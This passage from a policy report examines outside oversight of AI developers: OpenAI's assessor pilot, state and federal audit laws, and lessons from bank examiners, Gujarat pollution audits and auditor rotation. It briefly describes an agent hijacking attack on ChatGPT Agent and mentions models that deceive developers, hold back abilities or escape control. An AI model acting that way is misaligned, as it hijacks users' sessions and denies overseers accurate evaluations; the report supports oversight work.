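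The dismissals affect the November pilot regardless of who is right. Korbak and colleagues wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, though their own experience may have influenced that impression. Still, anyone at OpenAI who now talks to an assessor knows that the company dismissed people over contact with outsiders. A clear list of approved contacts could reassure the employees on it, who have explicit permission to talk, but it is likely to discourage everyone else.

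### The critics and OpenAI's reply

After the November announcement, all three dismissed researchers objected that the arrangement's structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to hide. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed really able to talk to employees, who "help you find your blind spots". None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff message one another. An assessor reading those messages would see what employees were worried about before anyone had prepared a document for outsiders.

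The contrast with METR's terms at Anthropic is plain enough:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about subversion | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Material for agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, selected tests and documents |
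| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Employees whom OpenAI authorises | Researchers whom OpenAI approves |
| Possible redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

The most serious gap may be that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which thezvi considers an embedded evaluator's primary function. California had just sued OpenAI when the company announced the assessors, according to ITPro. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and that OpenAI's culture put growth before safety. The assessors' reports may cover how OpenAI's models behave, but the assessors have no mandate to examine the company's culture or decisions.

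Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, replied that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it had chosen because they mattered most for assessing key safety claims. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, pointed to the lack of standards and said OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. The company added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't yet on the approved list, and that they have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally.

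The lack of standards explains why the four contracts differ, but not why they fall short of what Altman promised. Anthropic had agreed to broader terms a month earlier without any standards to guide it. OpenAI could argue that four organisations inside the company pose a greater risk of leaks than one, and that a short pilot is a sensible way to find out what works. Despite his criticism, thezvi was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible partners when nobody was forcing it to. He also thought it an excellent sign that OpenAI later released data on its models' *perplexity* (a measure of how well they predict text) over time.

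Transluce is due to return in early 2027, when it should become clear whether access deepens. By mid-November, Transluce and OpenAI had agreed on the intention but not finalised the details.

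## Government institutes and audit laws

METR's team at Anthropic and the four groups of assessors at OpenAI depend on agreements that the companies chose to sign. Government evaluators have mostly relied on voluntary agreements too. The US and UK institutes can't compel a developer to hand over a model, so they test what developers agree to share. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of the largest developers, though the audits don't begin until 2028. A bill in Congress would go further and give licensed inspectors a legal right of access to a developer's records, systems and staff.

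### Testing by agreement

CAISI, the US institute, works voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Its work with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent in 2025 shows what continued contact can produce. CAISI found two security flaws that OpenAI, by its own account, at first thought its other protections had made harmless. CAISI then combined them with a way of hijacking an AI agent through the material it reads, and the full attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the agent's session and impersonate the user on sites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. A team with only a few days might have found the two flaws and accepted OpenAI's view that nobody could exploit them.

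UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and did not tie the work to a single release. OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of the safeguards and versions of models with some protections removed, and the institute sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

The public learned of both projects from OpenAI's account, and the company had an incentive to stress that it had fixed the problems. An institute that depends on a developer's consent also has little recourse when its access is inadequate. UK AISI, for example, could not properly test the final safeguards on GPT-5.5 and had no legal power to demand better access.

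President Trump kept this voluntary approach in an executive order of 2 June 2026 on government access to new models. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days of access before release, and Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the signed version requests only a month. A consultant cited by the trade publication PPC Land attributes the delay in signing to industry pushback, including from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI. Even a month would be long by past standards, since UK AISI had received one version of Claude a week before its launch. But developers can decline to provide access. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) says the framework continues the voluntary testing commitments that the Biden administration obtained in 2023, now with a focus on cybersecurity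 and national security. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order.

The White House Accord of 29 September, which partly prompted OpenAI's November pilot, is also voluntary. According to the Associated Press, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it, and it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. A company could dismiss its auditor without breaking the law, although it would be breaking a public promise.

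### The new audit rules compared

Most AI safety laws require developers to assess their own risks and publish the results. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) puts the California and New York laws and parts of the European Union's AI Act in this group. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they meet some of the Act's duties, also calls for independent outside evaluation of the riskiest models. It allows exceptions, such as when a developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

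Illinois has made outside audits a legal requirement. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It takes effect at the start of 2027, and the first audits follow a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party.

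The table compares the audits in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* with the two kinds of review in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced. Both texts cover only developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act: annual audit | FRONTIER Act: continuing assessment |
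|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| Frequency | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly | Reports at least every six months, and whenever the government orders one |
| Examiner | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer, or the reverse | As in Illinois | An organisation licensed by the Commerce Department |
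| Main question | Does the developer follow the Act and its own safety framework? | Does the developer follow its own safety framework? | Are the framework and safeguards adequate? |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary | Materials, records, staff and systems reasonably necessary | As for the annual audit, on request and unredacted |
| Largest ordinary penalty | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |

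### What an Illinois audit would check

An Illinois auditor would mainly check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Each large developer must publish a framework that covers ten subjects, including the capability levels it treats as dangerous, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models internally. The law does not set those levels or specify which safeguards are adequate, so a developer with a lax framework could pass its audit by following it.

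The audit would still fill a gap, because outsiders have rarely made this check. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have enough authority to do their jobs.

The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. The developer may require the auditor to read material on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish it with a summary. It can first redact trade secrets and information that bears on security or public safety, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

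Illinois law gives the auditor no right to publish its own assessment or to object publicly to redactions, which leaves the auditor weaker in this respect than METR is at Anthropic. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general can request the report, but they are entitled only to the redacted version, so they may be unable to judge whether the redactions were fair.

A bad report would not stop a developer from releasing a model or lead to an automatic penalty. If the report showed that the developer had broken its own framework, only the attorney general could sue for a civil penalty. The maximum for a first violation is 0.2% of the revenue threshold at which the law applies to a company, and a far smaller share of what OpenAI or Anthropic earns. Because developers are penalized for breaking their own promises, the law also gives them a reason to promise less. A developer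 that weakens its framework must publish a justification within 30 days, which may discourage the most obvious rollbacks.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the law, which OpenAI called "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws". Their support suggests that they expect the audits to be manageable. They may also have supported it because they prefer similar rules everywhere, since Crowell & Moring consider the three state laws a national standard in practice.

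### Continuing assessment under the FRONTIER Act

The federal bill would come much closer to creating a continuing arrangement for the largest developers. Each would have to retain an *independent verification organisation*, licensed by the Commerce Department to assess whether the developer's safeguards are adequate. The assessment would cover internal use of models as well as public release, which addresses METR's January 2025 objection that testing just before release comes too late.

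A regular assessment would go through these steps:

1. The verifier sends its report to the developer and the government at the same time, with recommended fixes and a description of any limits on its access.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier what it has done or will do about the recommendations.
3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
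4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the government a summary that includes the verifier's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

The first step clearly improves on the arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic, where the company sees a draft before anyone else outside the evaluator. Officials could also read the unredacted report on request and review a redaction that seemed too broad. A verifier that concluded that new information overturned an earlier favourable finding would have to report this within seven days. By comparison, METR's November finding about Anthropic's early warning threshold concerned the models as of mid-July.

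The bill's test of adequacy is less convincing. The bill treats mitigation as acceptable if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A verifier would have to weigh, say, possible medical discoveries against a small chance of mass death. METR and its peers have experience measuring capabilities and testing safeguards, but little experience estimating a model's benefits to society. Two competent verifiers could agree on all the technical facts and still disagree about whether the mitigation is adequate.

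The bill would give verifiers some reason to be strict. The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. However, a licensed verifier would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by its wilful misconduct. The immunity might persuade a small nonprofit to take on work that could otherwise bankrupt it, but victims would have little recourse against a careless verifier.

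The field is so small that too few qualified verifiers might apply. To allow for this, the bill starts the duty only a year after the government licenses the first verifier with room for a client, and it requires an annual report to Congress on the market's capacity and independence.

The consequences of a bad result would depend on how urgent the danger is. A verifier that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A first order could last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, renewable if the Secretary made a new finding. A developer that ignored an order would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years.

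For less urgent problems, the bill relies more on publicity. A developer would have to answer each report or risk a penalty. But the bill imposes no general duty to follow the verifier's recommendations, although later regulations could require some fixes. A developer could therefore reply that it disagreed and continue, while the verifier recorded its objection.

### Access that a developer can't withdraw

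A law of this kind could give an outsider access even after relations with the developer had worsened. In the earlier hypothetical, an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor at OpenAI was off for ten days, and OpenAI could decline to confirm it. Under the bill, a licensed verifier could demand the logs and interview the engineer's colleagues. OpenAI could argue that these were not reasonably necessary for the assessment, but it could no longer decide the matter itself. The bill gives the verifier no power to sue, but the verifier could refer the refusal to the US attorney general and to state attorneys general who had joined the scheme. They could seek daily penalties and ask a court to order access.

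The bill would also let the government order an extra assessment at any time without a developer's invitation, including after a serious incident. The U.S. House of Representatives text counts any loss of control of a model as a serious incident. Illinois counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, though a separate category covers models that deceive their developer in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified under the federal definition, but OpenAI could have argued that it fell outside the Illinois one. Under the bill, officials could have ordered a study of OpenAI's safeguards and of the compromise of its infrastructure, both of which OpenAI had excluded from the six-day investigation.

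The bill would guarantee access for a licensed verifier, but not for any particular one. The developer would choose its verifier, and the bill would not stop it from hiring another after a harsh report. Illinois also lets the developer choose its auditor. An evaluator that had spent two years learning a company's systems could lose its place even though the legal right of access continued.

A law also needs political support to last. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page discussion draft that would have given CAISI a statutory basis and $300 million over three years. The draft's audit requirements would have expired after those three years unless Congress renewed them.

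### Amodei's proposal and the case against mandates

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued that disclosure laws were no longer enough. Anthropic had supported such laws while the form of the risks was unclear, but Amodei thought Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking abilities had alarmed governments and banks, had made it clear. He called for qualified third parties to test every model above a set level of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. He wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a model's release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk, with safeguards against political favouritism in those decisions.

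This power is stronger than the one in the FRONTIER Act, under which the government could intervene only against an imminent catastrophe. Amodei takes the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as his model, which must approve an aircraft before it carries passengers. The comparison is also a warning, because the FAA delegated most of its checks on the 737 MAX to Boeing.

Anthropic published a detailed framework alongside the essay. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework would require each of the largest developers to publish a risk report at least every six months and to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it. To stop developers from shopping around for a lenient evaluator, Anthropic proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators. That would address a weakness in both the Illinois law and the federal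 bill.

Amodei also gave the best argument against mandates, which is that regulators often lack the information to write good rules for a new technology, and a law is hard to change once it turns out to target the wrong thing. Drawing on experience with Anthropic's own safety policy, he wrote that a fixed list of requirements can end up directing 95% of compliance work to matters of little importance while missing some of the largest risks. A company can revise its policy in weeks, but a legislature may take years to change a law. For this reason he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks.

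He believes the risks are now clear enough to justify binding rules. That is persuasive for hacking, where a tester can watch a model break into a system, but less so for loss of control, which has no accepted test, as Cotra pointed out. A government relying on today's tests could wrongly block a release or wrongly allow one. The FRONTIER Act partly avoids rigid rules by letting verifiers propose their own methods and requiring them to keep those methods current, but this may make results from different verifiers hard to compare.

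Industry groups have focused on a different objection, the cost of complying with many separate state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. The estimate rests on the association's own assumptions, and almost all of the sum is extra tax revenue it expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence about the cost of safety audits for a handful of very large companies. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told Saxena for *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that third-party auditing already had support from both large developers and safety advocates.

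The more contested part of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, including audits. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would preserve stricter state laws, but by 29 November the sponsors had not published the revised text. In September Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote in December. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

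## Evidence from bank examiners, pollution auditors and company auditors

Inspectors who return to the same company year after year are common outside AI. When Anthropic announced METR's employee-level access in October, it compared the arrangement to regulators permanently stationing inspectors in the largest banks, according to UA.News. The record of bank examiners is less encouraging than the comparison suggests. An experiment with factories in India provides better evidence on how to keep a paid inspector honest, and accountants have argued for decades about how long an auditor should stay with one client.

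### How examiners work inside large banks

The largest American banks have teams of government examiners who work on site all year. Most of these examiners belong to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises nationally chartered banks, or to the Federal Reserve, the central bank. Examiners visit smaller banks every 12 or 18 months.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) describes such an examination. Supervisors read the bank's documents, review its loans and meet its managers. They then rate the bank from 1 (least concern) to 5 on its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market swings, and give it an overall rating on the same scale. A poor rating can raise the bank's premium for deposit insurance, and regulators consult the ratings when deciding whether to approve a merger or lend to the bank in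 an emergency.

Examiners also have legal powers that no AI evaluator has. METR, for example, can't compel anyone at Anthropic to answer a question or change anything. Examiners of national banks may look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Supervisors may accept a written commitment to fix a modest problem, but if the problem is serious, they can order the bank to stop a practice, suspend or remove senior managers, or end its deposit insurance, which few banks would survive.

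Congress passed a law that lets a bank show its supervisor legally privileged documents without losing the privilege against anyone else. Anthropic has no such assurance if it shares privileged material with a nonprofit such as METR, which may be one reason it withholds that material.

METR can publish its findings, which gives it one advantage over a bank examiner. Bank ratings are confidential, and examiners usually deal with problems in private. This secrecy is tolerable because examiners can order a remedy. An embedded evaluator that needs Anthropic's approval to publish would also be unable to order a remedy, so the comparison with banks fits METR much better than it fits such an evaluator.

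The OCC gets most of its money from fees paid by the banks it supervises, but a bank has to pay them whatever the examiners conclude. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, though it can change its supervisor by changing its charter, the licence under which it operates. JPMorgan Chase moved its main bank from a national charter to a state one and back between 1996 and 2010. Banks change charters for various reasons, but Agarwal and colleagues cite research suggesting that some look for the more lenient supervisor. An AI developer chooses its evaluator directly, and experts told Reuters that they doubted the evaluators' independence for this reason.

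To keep lead examiners from getting too close to a bank, the OCC and the Federal Reserve move them to another bank after several years. A federal law also bars senior examiners from working for a bank they recently oversaw until a year after they leave the regulator. Anthropic and METR could copy both rules without new legislation, although METR would need enough qualified people to replace those it moved.

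Jacob Krell, a specialist at the security company Suzu Labs, doubted that six people could audit Anthropic. He told Global Security Mag that the comparison with bank examiners works against the company, because large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expected the six to spend most of their time just keeping up with an employee's volume of documents. He would judge Anthropic's seriousness by whether the number of embedded evaluators grows as its models become more capable.

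The Federal Reserve's *FRB New York Operations Review Internal Team Scope Memorandum* (2009) put that year's growth in the New York Fed's bank supervision group at the equivalent of 96.5 staff, or 18.2%, implying that the group had about 530 people before the expansion. They covered many banks, and banks are much larger organisations than Anthropic, so METR doesn't need hundreds of people. But the memorandum warned that the hiring had significantly raised the risk of operational mistakes. Many recruits had useful industry experience but needed time to learn to think like supervisors. Evaluators could face the same problem if they expanded quickly by hiring from AI companies.

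### The Beim report on the New York Fed

In 2009 the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had not done more before the financial crisis. Beim interviewed staff and wrote a confidential report, which became public through the official inquiry into the crisis.

Beim described supervisors who deferred too much to the banks. They depended on bank employees for information and thought they would get more of it by avoiding confrontation. Inside the New York Fed, staff were reluctant to disagree with their superiors, and the search for consensus slowed decisions and softened findings. Some interviewees used the word "capture", and one said it had set in within three weeks of their starting the job.

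The report is weak evidence about how common capture is. Beim relied on people's memories after a disaster, when many had reason to blame the institution's culture. He also had no comparison group of examiners who visited banks without staying, so his interviews can't show that working on site caused the deference.

They are more useful for showing how it might happen. The New York Fed's examiners had a legal right to the banks' records but behaved as if access depended on the banks' goodwill. Formal powers save little time when an examiner doesn't know which record to ask for and a helpful employee does. An AI evaluator with no such powers depends on goodwill far more, as METR has acknowledged about its own work.

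Beim's account also suggests that capture can begin within the inspecting organisation. An examiner who stays sceptical can do little if a superior edits the finding to preserve the relationship, and rotating on-site examiners would not fix that. METR could reduce the risk by having someone with no role in negotiating access decide the final wording, but Anthropic's confidentiality rules leave few people at METR who could read the evidence and do that job.

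### What happened when examiners alternated

An inspector's leniency is hard to measure because a good rating may simply mean that the bank is sound. Comparing supervisors across different banks doesn't help much, since banks partly choose their supervisor. Agarwal and colleagues got around this problem by using a law intended to reduce paperwork.

State-chartered banks have both a state and a federal supervisor. Until the mid-1990s, both could examine a bank in the same cycle. After a 1994 law, they began to take turns, every 12 months for larger banks and every 18 months for smaller ones. The turns followed a fixed schedule regardless of the bank's condition. If federal examiners gave the same banks worse ratings than state examiners did, across many banks and turns, the difference had to come from the examiners.

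Agarwal and colleagues studied bank examinations from 1996 to 2010 and found that federal examiners were about twice as likely as state examiners to downgrade a bank. State examiners partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading banks more often. Both groups applied the same rules and the same rating scale. They differed most over the quality of a bank's management, which leaves the most room for judgement.

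After a federal examination, the banks also reported more bad loans, held more capital relative to their risks and made lower profits, which suggests that examiners had made them admit and correct problems. Some of these changes began shortly before the federal examiners arrived. If banks made them to prepare for the stricter examiner, the true difference in strictness was probably larger than the ratings show.

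The federal examiners' greater strictness seems to have been justified. States whose examiners were more lenient than their federal counterparts had more bank failures, and fewer of their banks repaid the government aid they received in the financial crisis. A large gap between the state and federal ratings of a bank also predicted later trouble at that bank. This part of the study is correlational, so other differences between the states may explain some of the result. One of the four authors worked at the New York Fed, itself a federal supervisor, but bank failures are on the public record, so counting them doesn't depend on the researchers' judgment.

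The largest factor in state examiners' leniency was local unemployment. They seem to have been reluctant to be strict with banks when the local economy was weak, which is also when strict examination matters most. They also tended to be more lenient where they had less money and fewer trained staff. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that corruption explained the leniency, including the idea that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of a job there. In an earlier version of the study, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) had partly attributed the leniency to capture by the industry, so the motives are less certain than the difference between the two groups.

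The study didn't test resident examiners, the teams that stay in one very large bank, and nobody has run the same comparison on them. Alternation applied only to banks with one of the two best ratings, and most were small. In 1996 the average bank in the sample had assets of $95 million if its federal supervisor was the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and $160 million if it was the Federal Reserve.

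Still, the findings suggest that common standards would not by themselves make AI evaluators equally strict, particularly on matters of judgement, such as whether a model might deceive its developer. An evaluator can also become lenient without liking the company or hoping for anything from it. The findings on resources are a warning for a field made up of small nonprofits and of government institutes whose ministers want AI companies to invest.

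This method would be hard to apply to AI evaluators. Two evaluators could take turns at the same developer, but the developer might replace its main model between visits, and there is no shared five-point scale for comparing their verdicts. A better test would have both examine the same model independently and publish where they disagreed. Switching from joint examinations, where the stricter examiner was always present, to alternating ones made bank supervision more lenient. Rotating AI evaluators could have the same effect if the replacement is more lenient.

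Having two supervisors doesn't guarantee action either. Washington Mutual, which had about $300 billion in assets, failed in 2008, the largest bank failure in US history. A congressional investigation blamed delays caused by inconsistent oversight by the Office of Thrift Supervision, the bank's main regulator, and the FDIC, which insured its deposits. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, says the two agencies failed to act decisively because they coordinated poorly. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce could have a similar problem at OpenAI if each found part of the same weakness and none could tell the others.

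### The pollution experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire outside auditors. Each auditor visits a plant three times a year, measures its pollution and sends the results to the state regulator. Plants chose and paid their own auditors, though the rules were strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

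Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that a plant could buy an audit report for less than it cost to take the measurements. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently didn't take all the samples they reported.

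With the regulator's cooperation, the researchers tested a different arrangement on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They chose 233 of them by lot and left the other 240 under the old rules. For the chosen plants, the arrangement had four parts:

1. *Random assignment.* The researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to accept the result.
2. *Central payment.* Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool, enough to do the work properly and make a modest profit.
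3. *Back-checks.* Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about the checks but not which readings would be checked.
4. *Pay for accuracy.* In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000, and the rest 40,000.

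Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced back-checks at plants under the old rules, which showed how inaccurate ordinary audits were. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for fine particles in the air, but the back-checks found 59% of them over it. In the auditors' reports, 73% of readings fell in the narrow band just below the limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean, compared with 19% in the back-checks. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

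Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, which shows that the same auditors became more honest when their incentives changed, rather than better auditors joining. They were still not completely honest, putting 39% of their particle readings just below the limit, where the back-checks found 14%.

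When the researchers measured emissions again about six months after the last audits, plants with the reformed audits emitted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than plants under the old rules. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Nearly all of the improvement came from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The size of the average effect also depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and it fell to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings. They had good reason to think the extreme readings were genuine, since those plants had long records of violations.

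More honest reports changed how plants behaved because the regulator acted on bad reports, most harshly on the worst. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants in the sample. An AI developer that receives a bad report today mainly risks embarrassment, so more honest evaluations might not have the same effect on how safely it behaves.

The researchers introduced the four parts together, so they could not measure each one's effect separately. They found signs that pay for accuracy helped, because auditors' pollution readings rose sharply when it began. Auditors who had recently had a back-check also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, presumably because they thought someone might check there too. But each part probably depends on the others. Back-checks do little if the plant can replace an auditor who reports honestly,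 and random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the work.

Random assignment could be adopted for AI evaluation with few changes. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a body they don't control could assign evaluators at random from a list of qualified ones. The common fund would matter less to METR, which takes no payment from developers, but random assignment would still matter because a developer can decide not to invite back an evaluator it doesn't pay. Random assignment requires enough comparable evaluators to choose from, though. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while only a handful of organisations can assess whether a model is hiding its intentions.

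A back-check would also be feasible for part of the work. A second evaluator could repeat a random sample of tests on the same saved version of a model, or read a random sample of the transcripts behind a published finding. METR did something similar at OpenAI when it drew messages at random to see how much evidence it was missing, but that checked the company's selection, and nobody regularly checks METR this way. Single results would differ because models don't respond identically each time, but a bias could still show up across many tests, as it did across many pollution readings despite daily variation.

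Paying evaluators for accuracy is much harder to copy, because it requires a true value to compare their findings with. A back-checker can measure the particles in a chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Evaluators have no comparable measure for the risk of losing control of a model. If they were paid for agreeing with a second evaluator instead, they might learn to give the conventional answer.

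### How long a company should keep its auditor

Gujarat's three-year limit on auditors didn't prevent widespread false reporting, presumably because the plant would also choose the next auditor. The same kind of limit has been the main point of dispute in company accounting, where a company usually chooses and pays the firm that checks its books. Supporters of compulsory rotation think that an auditor who expects to be replaced has less reason to please the client, and that a successor may find what the predecessor overlooked. Opponents reply that a new auditor knows too little about the company to notice problems.

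After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. It requires the partner who leads a listed company's audit, and the partner who reviews it, to hand over after five years, but lets the company keep the same audit firm indefinitely. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US securities regulator testified, without success, in favour of rotating the firms too.

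A 2014 European Union regulation requires listed companies, banks and insurers to change their audit firm after ten years. Member states may extend this to 20 years if the company puts the audit out to public tender, or to 24 if it uses two audit firms jointly. The partners who lead the audit must also rotate, after seven years at most.

Research on audit-firm tenure gives some support to opponents of short tenure limits. In *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports*, Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds (2002) compared US companies by how long they had kept their audit firm. They found that financial reports were of lower quality when the firm had served for two or three years than when it had served for four to eight, and they found no decline at nine years or more. In *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, Carcello and Nagy (2004) found that fraud was more likely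 in an auditor's first three years with a client, and they found no sign that it became more likely after a long tenure.

These studies are weakened by the fact that companies don't change auditors at random. A company that is hiding something may change more often, so a new auditor may inherit more problems without causing them. Evidence from Italy partly addresses this, because Italy forced companies to change audit firms after nine years, long before the rest of the EU required such changes. In *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) found that incoming auditors in Italy worked more hours in their first year, but the quality of reported earnings was still lower in the early years after a change. Changing auditors therefore seems to cause a loss of knowledge even when the law sets the date.

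Long service by one person may be riskier than long service by one firm. In *Audit Partner Tenure and Audit Quality*, Carey and Simnett (2006) found that Australian audit partners who had long served the same client were less likely to warn that a financially troubled company might not survive. The evidence is mixed, because another of their measures of audit quality showed no such decline. Still, it fits fairly well with the American rule of replacing the partner but not the firm, which brings in fresh judgement while keeping the firm's files and experience.

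This division could carry over to AI. METR caught its own error about Anthropic's employee survey because it returned to the same evidence, and a compulsory change of evaluator after a year or two would lose that kind of knowledge. Replacing only the lead evaluator every few years would lose much less. But while three years is a short time to spend learning about a company that will exist for decades, a developer's models may change beyond recognition in that time. Much of an evaluator's technical knowledge could therefore become outdated even without rotation, though the evaluator would still know the company's people, records and habits.

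Anthropic's confidentiality rules make it harder to replace an individual evaluator than an audit partner. A new audit partner can read the firm's working papers on the client. METR could not easily prepare a successor this way, so the newcomer would need to join the team some months before the other person leaves. Changing the evaluating organisation would be harder still, because it requires other organisations that can do the job, and the EU's audit rules are designed for a market with several large firms that can.

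The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit corporation that inspects audit firms, decides which of them may audit listed companies, and can investigate and fine them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, which could revoke an evaluator's accreditation and whose standards would need final government approval. Such a body could commission back-checks like those in Gujarat if it had a method that evaluators agreed on. Accountants have detailed rules on what counts as revenue or debt, and they can learn from companies that later corrected their accounts, went bankrupt or turned out to be fraudulent. AI evaluators so far have few confirmed failures to learn from, so it is harder for them to find out which of their reassuring verdicts were wrong.

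## What access an evaluator needs

The access an evaluator needs depends on the claim it is checking. A developer may claim that a model cannot do something dangerous, that the model does not pursue aims that conflict with its instructions, or that the company follows its own safety rules. An evaluator can learn a lot about a model's abilities by testing it, but cannot determine that way whether the company followed its rules.

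### Claims that a model cannot do something

Suppose a developer claims that its new model cannot help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. A single success in a realistic test would refute the claim. Failures support it only if the testers tried hard enough, and their access limits what they can try.

The released model is poorly suited to this test because it refuses dangerous requests whether or not it could answer them. Limits on how many requests a customer can send may also leave an evaluator with too few results, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). The evaluator needs a version without refusal training, with the filters on its inputs and outputs switched off. Seeing the chain of thought then helps the evaluator tell whether the model lacks an ability or is holding back.

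Some abilities appear only rarely. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who tries 100 times has about a 10% chance of seeing it. Log-probabilities show how likely the model was to produce each fragment of its answer, so an evaluator who has them can often estimate how frequently the dangerous answer would occur from far fewer attempts. Fine-tuning the model on related tasks can also bring out an ability that ordinary questions miss.

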